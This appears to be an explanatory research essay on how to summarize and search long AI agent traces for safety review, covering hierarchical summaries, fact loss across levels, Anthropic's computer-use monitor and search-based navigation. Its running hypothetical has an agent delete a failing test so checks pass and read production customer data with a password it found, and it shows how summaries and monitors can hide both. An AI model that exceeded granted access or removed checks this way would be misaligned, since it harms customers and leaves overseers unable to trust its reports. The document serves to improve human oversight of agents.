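Sal adds up the importance of the chosen sentences. PCoh, parent-to-child coherence, is higher when the sentences in a child summary continue the subject of the parent sentence that opens it. CCoh drops by one for each reference, such as "the attack", to something the reader has not yet seen when reading from the top down. β and γ set the weight of coherence relative to importance. Each summary had to stay within a length limit, avoid repetition, and contain exactly one sentence for each child summary.

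SUMMA built its summaries from sentences copied from the articles. At every level, it could choose from all the original sentences for that period, so even the top summary drew directly on the articles instead of on lower summaries. A detail therefore could not gradually disappear from one level to the next.

When asked which format they preferred, 76% of paid online workers chose SUMMA over a timeline and 92% chose it over a long flat summary. To test learning, other workers read for three minutes and wrote down what they had learned, and another group judged whose description showed more knowledge. SUMMA's readers won 58% of comparisons with timeline readers and lost 25%, but they did about as well as readers of the flat summary, winning 40% and losing 38%. The advantage over timelines was weaker for topics such as the Kargil War, which consisted of many events of similar importance. Long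 stretches of an agent run look more like a series of similarly important events than a story with two or three big ones.

Christensen and colleagues also counted how many of a topic's main events appeared at each level:

| Events mentioned at this level or above | Top level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most important events | 63% | 81% | 96% |
| Five most important secondary events | 27% | 51% | 76% |

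Someone who read only the top level would have missed nearly three quarters of the secondary events. SUMMA rated sentences as more important if their words occurred often in the coverage, which is reasonable for news. In an agent's trace, the same measure would favor the query edits and leave out step 341, the only step where the agent read customer data.

True summaries of summaries came with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel. Their program summarized a text directly if it was short enough. Otherwise it cut the text into chunks, summarized each one, joined the summaries and summarized the result, repeating this until one summary remained. Books averaged about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens and usually needed four levels of summaries.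 Each summary was typically a fifth to a tenth as long as its input. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, as context for what had already happened in the story.

The best model's summaries were still much worse on average than people's, though over 5% of them scored six out of seven. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries inside the tree, because errors from every level ended up in them. Lack of context caused some of the errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. A reader with access to the tree could often trace an isolated fact back to the original passage.

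Models now accept much longer inputs, but runs have grown too. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, collected research runs that averaged only 33 steps but 8.2 million tokens, more than any model could read at once. Their system, DeepVerifier, therefore first summarizes every step, recording the source the agent visited and the facts it found there, without interpretation. It compares this synopsis with a list of common failures and writes narrow questions about the suspicious places, which another agent investigates. DeepVerifier rejected 71% of wrong answers, compared with 14% without the investigating agent.

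Many other systems keep a single running summary instead of a tree. *PRInTS* (2025), which scores the steps of information-seeking agents, has a model write a new summary at every step from the previous summary and the latest result. The web agent in *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) keeps details for its current subgoal and repeatedly condenses everything earlier. A running summary helps an agent decide what to do next. But a reviewer who received only the final version would have the most detail about the end of the run, and the text about step 58 would have been rewritten hundreds of times.

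### Anthropic's monitoring system

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company wanted to detect misuse, including kinds it had not foreseen and kinds that can't be detected from any single request. For example, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, an operation that fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the company's solution in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

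The system summarizes in two stages. In the first, a model summarizes each interaction, which is one input to Claude and its response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while its summary is only a few hundred tokens long. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the summarizer's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

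The second stage combines up to hundreds of interaction summaries, usually all from one user, into a usage summary. The usage summary breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. It can reveal a click farm even when each interaction looks harmless on its own.

The instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples for each, and the model assigns a tier as it summarizes. Anthropic uses the tiers to choose which material people review. The model must also flag clearly harmful activity that the instructions don't mention. For example, it once flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

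A human reviewer starts with the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they read the cited interactions to check the evidence, and a random sample of the user's other interactions to see whether the cited ones are typical.

Anthropic staff checked the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions and rating their accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale (yes, mostly, partially, no). A rating of "mostly" or better counted as good enough for judging harm, and 96% of the summaries met that standard for accuracy and 98% for completeness. If those rates held for a user with 300 interactions, about twelve summaries would have serious inaccuracies and six would have serious gaps, which might or might not affect the overall picture.

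Usage summaries were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. A rater can compare "the user asked Claude to click a button" with one interaction, but would have to read hundreds to verify "this account appears to be a click farm". Anthropic therefore checked these summaries during ordinary reviews and compared the harm classifications with the reviewers' judgments. Sumers and colleagues call the usage summaries highly reliable but give no figure. Reviewers opened the interactions only after a summary had indicated a possible violation, so the procedure is better at exposing false alarms than harmful accounts whose summaries looked innocent.

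### How loss compounds

The following table traces step 341 up through the three stages in the payment-service run.

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Step 341 | Logged in to the production database with a password from an old settings file and read rows from the customer table |
| Segment | Compared the results of the new queries with real customer records and found no differences |
| Subgoal | Checked the upgraded service against realistic data; the results matched |
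| Overview | Completed and checked the upgrade |

Each line is a fair summary of the one above it, but the first summary leaves out the password and the production system, and the second leaves out the customers.

Suppose each stage keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, independently of the other stages. The chance that the fact reaches the overview is then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

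or about 0.73. The payment-service run has two problems, and if they also survive independently of each other, both reach the overview with a probability of only 0.53.

Some measurements suggest that 0.9 is slightly too high. *RECON* (2025) tested a single stage that summarized retrieved documents and found that it lost needed information in 14 of 100 samples. A fact would survive three such stages with probability 0.64.

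The independence assumption can fail in either direction. The same model usually writes every level and tends to select similar facts each time, so a fact that survives the first stage may be likely to survive the others. Stages can also drop different kinds of facts, for example exact values at one stage and exceptions at the next. If each of the three stages would keep 90% of the original facts, the fraction that survives all three is between 0.7, when each stage would drop a different tenth, and 0.9, when all would drop the same tenth.

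A larger danger is that the share of facts kept falls with each round of summarizing. A fact often survives without the context that made it important. "Compared with real customer records" still describes step 341, but the next summarizer has no reason to see it as a breach. Zahn and Chana (2026) measured such a decline in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They placed 20 project rules, such as a client's ban on a particular database, in an 88-turn conversation and had a model summarize it repeatedly, with more work in between. After one round, 91% of the rules remained. If each later round had independently kept the same share, 83% would have remained after two rounds and 75% after three, but the actual figures were 62% and 46%. The model continued confidently and broke rules that the summaries had dropped.

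An average can also hide large differences between facts. Summaries tend to preserve the main story and lose exact values, negations and rejected options, according to *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026). In agent runs, the value of the result can depend on such details. For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents. One discovered by accident that an agent had set the sample size to 20 instead of 2,000, and another had seen one wrong condition in the code invalidate an experiment. If each of three stages kept such a detail with probability 0.5, only one in eight would reach the overview.

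Some problems become visible only across several segments. The agent did nothing wrong by finding the password at step 58, so there was little reason to include the discovery in that segment's summary. It became important only at step 341. Wu and colleagues had the same trouble with mystery novels, where an early detail turns out to matter later, and with slow developments whose individual signs were too minor for any chapter summary.

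A layered summary at least keeps the original steps. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) distinguishes memory systems that keep raw copies, and so can recover a dropped detail on request, from systems that discard the originals and accumulate errors. But a reviewer has to suspect a problem before going back to the raw steps, and may have only the overview to go on.

### Keeping severe steps in the overview

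One remedy is to write the higher summaries from the steps instead of from other summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with small games whose rules the players had to discover. Eight agents played one after another, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. For the two strongest models, a fact that was correct in one note was correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time. The chains still learned much less than a single agent that played all eight games and remembered everything.

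Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. In the games where the loss was greatest, letting the writers also read the full record of earlier games recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, with notes of the same length. A weaker model recovered 40%. Asking writers to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out or still open, changed little. The games are much smaller than real software work, but the result fits the password example, where a summarizer that reads only the segment summaries may miss a connection it could make by reading steps 58 and 341 together.

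For 480 steps, writing all three levels from the steps means reading each step three times instead of once. For a run of billions of tokens, no model could read the whole run to write the top level. A compromise that requires less reading is to bring back selected source text whenever the model merges summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) does this for legal and narrative texts because repeated merging can amplify invented content. Its versions replace the intermediate summaries with relevant passages, use such passages to correct them, or add citations. These versions consistently outperformed ordinary merging with the Llama 3.1 models. The program still has to choose the right passages, and it could leave out step 58.

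A second remedy is to pass severe items upward unchanged. The model rates the severity of each item in a segment, and a program copies the most severe ones, with their step numbers, into every level above. *CyberEvolver* (2026) uses a similar rule within one level. When its summarizer marks an observation as important, the program appends the original text to the summary. Once the model has recognized an item as severe, later stages can't lose or soften it. If the model recognizes 90% of severe items, a severe item reaches the overview with probability 0.9 instead of 0.73.

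Deciding how many items to pass up is harder. If every summary forwards only its most severe item, steps 212 and 341 both reach their subgoal summaries, but the customer data then displaces the deleted test from the overview. If the overview shows the top item from each of the six subgoals, both problems appear along with four harmless steps. Forwarding every item above a fixed severity keeps both problems and leaves out the harmless steps, but the list can grow long. If the model wrongly rates something as severe in one segment out of ten, the overview has about four false alarms for a run of 40 segments and about 400 for a run a hundred times as long. *ConCise* (2026) makes a similar trade-off in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The system adds each new conclusion to a list and never condenses the list again, so conclusions don't degrade but the text grows with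 every round.

Fixed fields help capture facts that a model might otherwise leave out. For agent runs, useful fields include files deleted, permissions used and checks skipped. The summarizer must fill in each field for every segment, even if the answer is "none", and a program merges the lists at the next level. Without a field for deleted files, a reader who sees no mention of deletions can't tell whether the agent deleted nothing or the summary left the deletions out.

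Some recent systems already summarize runs this way. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses four fields for the goal, the material the agent explored, its edits and its overall path, and tells the summarizer to describe actions without judging whether they were correct. The form in *GenMem* (2026) covers the decisive steps, the evidence and the likely point of failure. It also requires the summarizer to note when a run contains only an answer and no visible procedure. Fields cover only what the designer thought of, and Liu's ledger shows that a writer can't fill in a conclusion they haven't reached. A field for deleted files is easier to fill because the steps record the deletion.

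Programs can take some fields directly from the tool logs. A count of deleted files or production logins then skips the summarizing stages, so in the overview it is as complete and accurate as the log. In Zahn and Chana's test, all the rules kept in an external store survived, while more than half of those in the repeated summaries disappeared. Counts can also expose errors in the prose, for example if a summary mentions two deletions and the log has nine. But a total doesn't show which deletions matter, so the program should separately count deleted files that existed before the run.

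Finally, the model can write the whole tree to answer a stated question. Wu and colleagues added a question to every summarizing step and examined 100 of the resulting book summaries. They could answer 29 of the questions correctly from these summaries, compared with 10 from ordinary ones. A safety reviewer might ask whether the agent used any access that nobody had given it. Given that question, the model would be more likely to mention the password at the first stage, and perhaps its discovery at step 58. But it has to rebuild the tree for each new question, which takes another 47 calls for the payment-service run. Someone doing a routine review also doesn't know which question to ask, and a tree about unauthorized access could easily leave out the deleted test.

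### Two overviews of the payment-service run

Ordinary summarizing could produce an overview like this:

> The agent upgraded the payment service to the new version of the database library. It surveyed the existing code, rewrote the queries, fixed the failing tests and checked the service against realistic data. All tests pass.

This version leaves out both problems. Nearly all of its text repeats the six subgoals, which the reviewer can already see in the list below.

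With severe items passed up unchanged, fixed fields and counts from the logs, the overview could look like this instead:

> The upgrade is complete. All 145 remaining tests pass. There were 146 before the run.
>
> **Actions without permission**
> - Step 212: deleted an existing test after eleven failed attempts to repair it.
> - Step 341: read customer data in the production database, using a password found at step 58.
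>
> **Files deleted:** 9, including 1 that existed before the run
>
> **Databases used:** test (140 steps), production (1 step)
>
> **Checks skipped:** 1, the deleted test

The second version is longer, but a reviewer can still read it in under a minute and go directly to both problems.

Writing a good overview of an invented run is easy because its problems are already known. In a real run, the model would have to recognize that steps 212 and 341 were severe, and something would have to connect the password to its discovery hundreds of steps earlier. If neither happened, the list of unauthorized actions would be empty and could falsely reassure the reviewer. The overview would still include the test counts, the deleted file and the single production step, because they come from the logs. A reviewer who noticed any of them could open the steps behind it.

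## Starting from an overview or from a search

A reviewer who starts with an overview depends on what the overview mentions. The reviewer can instead search for a word such as "password", go straight to the steps that contain it, and then read the surrounding steps. Shneiderman's mantra puts the overview first, and many designers have followed it with little evidence that this order works best.

### A popular rule with little testing

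*Beyond Guidelines* (Craft and Cairns, 2005) examined 52 works that cited Shneiderman's paper. Of these, 34 described new visualization systems, seven proposed design methods, six evaluated systems, four classified them, and one discussed the field in general. The system builders often called the mantra a guiding principle, but few explained why they had chosen it or which parts of their design came from it. Craft and Cairns knew of no obvious study that had tested it.

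One of the six evaluations judged three 3D displays of hierarchies by whether they supported Shneiderman's seven tasks. A display can pass that check without helping anybody, because the check doesn't test whether the tasks are useful. Craft and Cairns still thought the mantra worked for most designers, but they wanted experiments to find out where it does and doesn't work.

It is also unclear what designers mean by an overview. In *The notion of overview in information visualization*, Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) went through 3,945 papers published between 2000 and 2008 and found 60 about overviews. The word appeared in 1,391 sentences. It meant a part of the screen, such as a small map in a corner, in 81% of them, and the user's awareness of what the data contain, how they are organized or how they are changing in only 14%. Authors tended to assume that the part of the screen would produce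 this awareness.

In the payment-service run, the list of six subgoals is an overview in the first sense. A reviewer can read all six and still not know that the agent entered the production system.

Of the 60 papers, 22 contained no evaluation. Sixteen reported experiments that compared an overview with a display that lacked one, such as a plain scrolling list, for a total of 23 comparisons. Users clearly tended to prefer the overview. They finished faster with it in half of the comparisons that measured time, and slower in four. Seventeen comparisons measured errors, and users made significantly fewer with the overview in two and significantly more in three. The error results give almost no support to putting an overview first, and they are the most relevant because a reviewer's misses and false alarms are errors.

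Hornbæk and Hertzum suspected that the design of the experiments partly explained the results. The navigation tasks were especially short, with a median of 80 seconds, and few experimenters asked what users had learned about the data as a whole. An overview could help in a four-hour review in ways that would not show up in an 80-second task.

### Preferring an overview without working better

An experiment with maps shows the split between preference and performance. In *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces*, Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant (2002) asked 32 people to answer ten questions about a map of Washington State and ten about a map of Montana. Everyone could zoom and pan. On one of the two maps, each person also had an overview, a small map in the corner that showed which part was on the main screen. Half the questions were about named places, such as which of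 two cities lay further north. The others required scanning an area, such as finding the first airport east of a certain county.

Afterwards, 26 of the 32 people preferred the display with the overview. They said it helped them navigate and keep track of where they were. But they answered no more accurately with it, and on one map they were slower.

| Map | When labels become readable | Average time without overview | Average time with overview |
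|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Counties first, then cities, then landmarks as the user zooms in | 68.8 seconds | 84.2 seconds |
| Montana | All at the same magnification | 107.8 seconds | 105.9 seconds |

Tasks on the Washington map took 22% longer with the overview, while the difference for Montana was not significant. People took 122 seconds to find the airport on the Washington map with the overview and 82 seconds without it, although Hornbæk and colleagues had expected the overview to speed up scanning.

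Switching between the two views may have slowed people down. Tasks took 20% longer when people moved or resized the box on the small map, and tasks with more switches tended to take longer. But people may also have turned to the overview because they were already having trouble with a task, so the switching may not explain the longer times.

Hornbæk and colleagues suggest that the Washington map hardly needed a separate overview because its labels guided people at every level. They used only two maps, so they could not separate the effect of the labels from other differences between the states. If they are right, a layered summary with informative text at every level may not need to keep the top level on screen while the reviewer reads the steps. They still recommended an overview in most cases because people were more satisfied with it. Satisfaction is a reasonable aim for a map in a visitor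 center, but in a safety review it matters more that the reviewer finds step 341.

### Results depend on the task

*A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) found similar disagreement across many experiments. It compared three ways to combine a broad view with a detailed one: showing the two side by side, replacing one with the other when the user zooms, and enlarging the chosen part in place while its surroundings stay visible. A layered summary could use any of these. People often preferred the side-by-side arrangement, but the fastest one depended on the task.

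Some of the tasks resemble parts of a review:

- Twenty people had to find a broken link in a telephone network and route calls around it. They took 58% longer when zooming replaced the whole view than when the surroundings stayed visible. The second display also let them open several places at once, so Cockburn and colleagues could not tell which feature had helped.
- In an abstract visual task, zooming worked better when people had little to remember, and several windows worked better when they had a lot to remember. A reviewer who wants to compare the discovery of the password at step 58 with its use at step 341 would probably do better with both steps open.
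- People had to find the one rectangle out of nine that had rounded corners, which they could see only at high magnification. They were fastest with an overview plus zooming, even though nothing in the overview distinguished the right rectangle. The overview helped them get from one candidate to the next. A list of uninformative segment names could help in the same way if the reviewer intended to open all of them.

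The experimenters in all three cases told people what to look for. A safety reviewer doing a routine review is not told this. A computer security experiment by Thompson and colleagues (2007), described by Hornbæk and Hertzum, comes closer to that situation. Participants received alerts about possible attacks on a network and had to determine the cause and decide whether an attack had occurred. One interface offered a visual overview of the network, and the other used typed commands. Participants were slower and less accurate with the overview on this task. But Thompson and colleagues also reported that the overview was better for discovering new attacks, while the commands gave participants better control for analyzing details.

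This is only one experiment, and its participants watched a network instead of reading a finished trace, but it suggests why neither starting point is always better. Typed commands suited people following up a particular alert, while the overview suited people who might notice something else.

### Analyzing or searching first

One alternative is to keep the overview but choose its contents differently. Researchers in visual analytics, a field that combines automatic analysis with interactive displays, argue that some data are too large or complex for an overview of everything to be useful. They propose that a program first analyze the data and show the important parts, after which the user can zoom, filter, run further analyses and ask for details. For the payment-service run, the overview could open with the deleted test and the production login. Anthropic's monitoring system also starts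 with analysis, with a model assigning a tier of harm before a person sees a summary. The program still needs criteria for what is important, whether someone supplies them or the program derives them.

In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009), van Ham and Perer proposed exploring very large graphs (sets of items joined by links) without a global overview. The user searches for an item, the system shows the most relevant items around it, and the user expands that context in any direction that looks promising.

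The first of their two arguments is that many people have no use for the global picture. A fraud analyst wants to know which accounts are connected to one suspicious account, and a programmer planning to change a function wants to know what depends on it. Neither can learn this from clusters and outliers in the whole graph.

The other argument is that a graph can be too large to send to every user's machine, and that privacy rules or other access restrictions may keep designers from seeing the full data they would need to prepare an overview in advance.

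The first argument fits a developer diagnosing a known failure, but not a routine safety review, where the reviewer has no suspicious account to start from. The practical argument is weak for a run of 480 steps, which any laptop can hold, but stronger for a run of two billion tokens. It could also apply to a short trace that contains customer data, if the company lets reviewers see only the parts they need.

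### Degree of interest

After a search, the program must select which surrounding items to show. The usual method gives each item a degree of interest, a score based on its general importance and its distance from the item the user is looking at. Furnas introduced this method in *Generalized Fisheye Views* (1986) after noticing that people know their own neighborhood in detail but only the landmarks of distant places. When he asked Texans to list ten states that a newly arrived child should know about, they named major states such as New York and California, but also nearby Arkansas.

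If y is the item in focus and x is any other item, the score is

$$\mathrm{DOI}(x \mid y) = \mathrm{API}(x) - D(x,y)$$

API stands for a priori importance, which is how much x matters regardless of the focus. D is the distance between x and y. The program shows every item whose score is above some threshold, or as many of the highest-scoring items as fit on the screen.

For a tree, Furnas measured distance by counting links, and treated items as less important the further they are from the top. The score is then

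$$\mathrm{DOI}(x \mid y) = -\big(d(x,\text{top}) + d(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose a reviewer of the payment-service run is looking at step 341. The step is three links below the top of the tree and zero links from itself, so it scores −3. Its segment is two links below the top and one link from the step, so it also scores −3, as do its subgoal and the whole run. The eleven other steps in the segment, the other segments under the same subgoal and the other five subgoals all score −5.

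With a threshold of −5, the display contains about 26 lines showing the step, its immediate neighbors, and its place in the run. This is a good way to keep a reviewer oriented after a jump into the middle of a trace. But step 58, where the agent found the password, is six links from that step and three from the top, so it scores −9, the lowest score in the tree, along with hundreds of unrelated steps.

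Furnas tested such displays with 20 people, who saw lines from an unfamiliar botanical classification and had to decide which of two came first. They were right 52% of the time with ordinary excerpts of 22 lines, which is about chance, 64% with one ordinary and one degree-of-interest view, and 75% with two degree-of-interest views. Furnas attributed the improvement to the structural information in the new views, which the ordinary excerpts lacked. In a later experiment that Cockburn and colleagues review, people also navigated program code faster when a degree-of-interest function determined which blocks to show. Both results concern navigation, which is only part of finding a fault.

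### Adding the search and following links

To use degree of interest after a search, van Ham and Perer added a term for the query, z:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(x \mid y,z) = \mathrm{API}(x) + \mathrm{UI}(x,z) - D(x,y)$$

UI (user interest) is higher for items that better match the query. The published paper has a plus sign before D, even where it restates Furnas's function. But it also describes interest as falling with distance from the focus, so distance must lower the score, as it does with Furnas's minus sign.

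They also replaced the tree with a graph, so that a link can join steps under different subgoals. A function called EI gives each link a positive length, which is larger if the link is less worth following. The distance D is the length of the shortest path.

In Furnas's tree, an item never scores higher than the item above it, so a program that works down from the top can stop as soon as the scores get too low. This doesn't hold in a graph, where a very interesting item can lie behind a dull one. A program that looks only at the immediate neighbors of the focus skips the dull item and never reaches the interesting one.

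The solution was to let interest spread. Each item keeps its own importance or takes a fraction of its most important neighbor's, whichever is larger:

$$\mathrm{API}_{\text{spread}}(x) = \max\left(\mathrm{API}(x),\ \delta \cdot \max_{n \in N(x)} \frac{\mathrm{API}_{\text{spread}}(n)}{\mathrm{EI}(x,n)}\right)$$

N(x) is the set of items with a link to x. The factor δ is below 1, so interest fades as it spreads. The same formula applies to UI, and the final score uses the spread versions of both.

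The program then chooses what to display:

1. Put the focus on a list of candidates.
2. Move the candidate with the highest score to the display.
3. Add that item's neighbors to the candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the display is full or no candidates remain.

This method is called greedy because it takes the best available candidate at each step. It can miss the best possible selection, but it is fast, and everything on the display is connected to the focus. When the user expands an item, the program adds only the few most interesting of its hidden neighbors. It also marks the most promising directions for further expansion.

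van Ham and Perer tried this on over 300,000 US federal court cases with 3.3 million citations between them. In one example, a user searches for "religion" and "discrimination" and picks a 1980 case about a dismissed employee. The display includes an important Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination that neither matches the search terms nor has a direct citation link to the chosen case. A display of every case within two citations would have contained 2,345 cases.

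In another example, the user searches for "evolution" to find disputes over biology. The chosen case is about the evolution of common law, and the user can tell it is the wrong match because the cases about biology are seven links away. Context can therefore expose a false match as well as add what the query missed. But both examples are demonstrations by two researchers who were not legal experts and who acknowledged that the method still needed rigorous testing with real users. Some heavily cited procedural cases also kept appearing although they were of little legal interest.

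### A search for "password", worked by hand

The following example uses eight steps of the payment-service run. A fixed rule gives an importance of 8 to any step that contacts the production system or deletes a file that existed before the run, and 0 to all others. A step that contains the word "password" gets 4 points for matching the search. A link joins two steps if they are consecutive in the same segment or if they used the same file or folder. Every link has length 1, and δ is 0.5.

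The reviewer searches for "password" and gets steps 58 and 60. Step 341 is not in the results because its command contains the password itself but not the word "password". The reviewer chooses step 58 as the focus.

| Step | What the agent did | API | UI | D | Score without spreading | Score with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Looked for calls to the old library | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 |
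| 58 | Opened an old settings file and found the password | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 0 = 6 |
| 59 | Read the old library's manual | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 |
| 60 | Read the service's login code | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 + 4 − 2 = 2.5 |
| 212 | Deleted the failing test | 8 | 0 | No path | None | None |
| 340 | Listed the folder of old settings files | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| 341 | Read customer data in the production system | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 + 1 − 2 = 7 |
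| 342 | Counted the matching rows | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 4 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5 |

Suppose the display has room for three steps. Without spreading, the program starts with step 58, and its next candidates, steps 57, 59 and 340, all score −1. If it breaks ties by taking the earlier step, it shows 57 and 59 and never reaches step 341.

With spreading, step 341 passes half of its importance to step 340, whose importance rises from 0 to 4. Step 340 also receives 2 points from the search match at step 58. Its score of 5 is higher than every other candidate's 2, so the program adds it. Step 341 then becomes a candidate with a score of 7, and the program adds that too. The reviewer sees steps 58, 340 and 341, which show how the agent got from finding the password to using it.

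The result depends on the links in the graph and on the rule that made production logins important. Without that rule, steps 57, 59 and 340 would tie again, this time at 1 point each. Step 341 would score −1, too low for one of the three places however the program broke the tie. If the agent had not returned to the settings folder at step 340, the graph would need another link, for example from the step that revealed a password to the step that used it.

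No choice of weights brings up step 212, the deleted test. It has the same importance as the production login, but no link in this small graph leads to it from the password. The full run might contain a long path to it, but the distance would lower its score.

Combining several kinds of interest into a single score also keeps users from seeing which of them raised an item, as Abello, Hadlak and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks*. A score of 7 for step 341 would mean little to a reviewer. A short note such as "production system, two links from your search result" would give the reasons for the score and make a badly chosen rule easier to notice.

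Reviewers may also want to start from two suspicious steps at once. According to Abello and colleagues, most systems handle multiple starting points by using either the distance to the nearest one or the average distance to all of them. Using the nearest keeps the steps around both starting points visible. Using the average favors steps that lie between them, which helps if the reviewer wants to know whether the two are connected.

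### Searching agent transcripts

Reviewers can already search agent traces with tools such as Docent (from the AI research organization Transluce) and Inspect Scout. They can search for exact words, or describe a behavior in ordinary language and have a language model look for it.

These two kinds of search fail in different ways. A search for exact words takes little compute, is predictable, and can be repeated by anyone. In the payment-service run, it would return every step that mentions passwords, including harmless ones such as reading the login code at step 60. It would miss step 341 and any step that says "credentials" or "secret key" instead.

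A reviewer could instead ask for steps in which the agent used access that nobody had given it. A language model could then find step 341 even though it doesn't contain the word "password". But if the model reads each step separately, step 341 looks like an ordinary database login, with no sign of whether the agent had permission. The model also needs the original instructions and preferably step 58. It has to read the whole trace again for each new question, which is easy for 480 steps but takes a lot of compute for two billion tokens.

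Either search can find details that the summaries left out, but only if it covers the raw steps. A search of the ordinary summaries for "production", for example, would not lead to step 341.

An empty search result can mean that the agent never did the thing in question, that the query didn't match the words the agent used, or that the relevant step was never logged. A reviewer can reduce this doubt by trying several phrasings and checking the operating system's records as well as the trace.

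Even a perfect search finds only what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer worried about passwords can find the production login and approve the run without learning that the agent deleted a test, because they didn't think to search for deleted tests. An overview can alert them to the deletion anyway, but only if the overview mentions it or hints at it.

### Choosing and combining the two

What the reviewer knows at the start is a good guide to where to begin:

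| Reviewer | Known at the start | Where to begin | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| User deciding whether to accept the work | The task and any rules given to the agent | Overview | Search for actions that would break those rules |
| Developer diagnosing a failure | The wrong result, and often an error message | Search for the message or the affected file | Follow links back to earlier steps |
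| Safety reviewer after an incident | An affected account or system | Search for that account or system | Expand the context, then read the overview for other misconduct |
| Safety reviewer doing a routine check | Nothing specific | Overview with facts from the logs | Run standard searches and open some segments that look harmless |

The developer has the strongest case for starting with a search. The wrong result is already something specific to investigate, and reading about five successful subgoals would only delay the diagnosis. After an incident, the reviewer should also start with a search but not stop there, because an agent that misused one account may have done something else that no query about that account would find.

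A routine safety check needs both an overview and searches. The designer can write a set of searches in advance, for deleted tests, borrowed passwords, production logins and disabled checks, and run them on every trace. The overview then shows how many matches each search found, even if there were none. The reviewer doesn't need to start with a suspicion, because the searches are based on what earlier reviewers suspected.

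The overview can also show search matches. Cockburn and colleagues describe scrollbars that mark where a document matches a search. A timeline of the 480 steps could mark matching steps in the same way, and the list of subgoals could show the number of matches beside each name. The reviewer would then see that "production" has a single match, under "Check the upgraded service against realistic data", and could open step 341 with its segment and subgoal still visible.

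Standard searches cover only the kinds of misconduct someone has already thought of. To find a new kind, the reviewer has to notice something odd while reading the overview or segments opened without a particular reason. If the reviewer finds one, the designer can add a search for it and run it on older traces too.

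## Labels that tell the reviewer what a collapsed part contains

Whether reviewers start from an overview or a search, they soon have to decide which collapsed items to open, usually from the labels alone. In the payment-service run, a reviewer who reads the label "Check the upgraded service against realistic data" has no reason to expect that the collapsed part contains a production login.

### Information scent

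In *Information Foraging* (1999), Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto explained such choices with mathematics that biologists use for animals looking for food. An animal that feeds on scattered bushes spends some of its time eating and some moving from bush to bush. It does best if it maximizes its rate of gain:

$$R = \frac{G}{T_B + T_W}$$

G is the value of what a person finds when looking for information, T<sub>B</sub> is the time they spend getting from one source to the next, and T<sub>W</sub> is the time they spend inside the sources. Someone reviewing an agent run spends T<sub>B</sub> reading labels and opening items, and T<sub>W</sub> reading steps.

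The reviewer has to estimate a segment's value before opening it. Pirolli and Card called this estimate *information scent*, a person's imperfect impression of how valuable a source is and how much effort it would take to use, based on cues such as the words of a link, a citation or an icon.

Their computer model calculates scent from associations between words. If i is a word in the reader's goal and j is a word in the label, the strength of the association is

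$$S_{ji} = \ln \frac{P(i \mid j)}{P(i)}$$

P(i) is the share of passages in a large collection of text that contain the goal word, and P(i | j) is its share among passages that contain the label word. Unrelated words score zero. The scent of a label is the sum over all such pairs, weighted by how much attention the reader gives to each label word. In later versions of the model, the chance that a reader opens item k depends on its scent V<sub>k</sub> and on the scent of everything else in the list. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

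$$P(k) = \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_m e^{V_m}}$$

Suppose a reviewer is looking for misused passwords. The word "password" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 passages, but in 50 of every 1,000 that contain "login". A label whose only relevant word is "login" then has a scent of ln 50, or about 3.9. If the other five labels in a list of six are unrelated to passwords, the reviewer opens the right one first with probability 50/55, or 91%. If none of the six labels is related to passwords, the chance of opening the right one first falls to one in six.

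Scent therefore depends on the goal as well as the label. "Fix failing tests" is a strong cue for a developer whose test broke but a weak one for someone looking for misused access. A safety reviewer doing a routine check has the weakest cues, because "anything wrong" is a vague goal that ordinary task names have little to do with.

### Good displays need good labels

Pirolli, Card and Mija Van Der Wege tested how scent affects searching in a hyperbolic tree, a display that enlarges the item in focus and shrinks the rest toward the edge of a circle. The tree fits many more items on the screen than an ordinary list does. They compared the tree with the Windows file explorer, where users open folders in an indented list.

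*Visual Information Foraging in a Focus + Context Visualization* (2001) measured the scent of a search task by having people look only at the upper branches of a tree and guess where the answer was. The scent counted as stronger when more people guessed correctly. The study also tracked users' eye movements. People who detected a strong scent reached their goal faster with a hyperbolic tree than with a conventional browser. When the scent was weak or absent, people searched the crowded parts of the display less efficiently.

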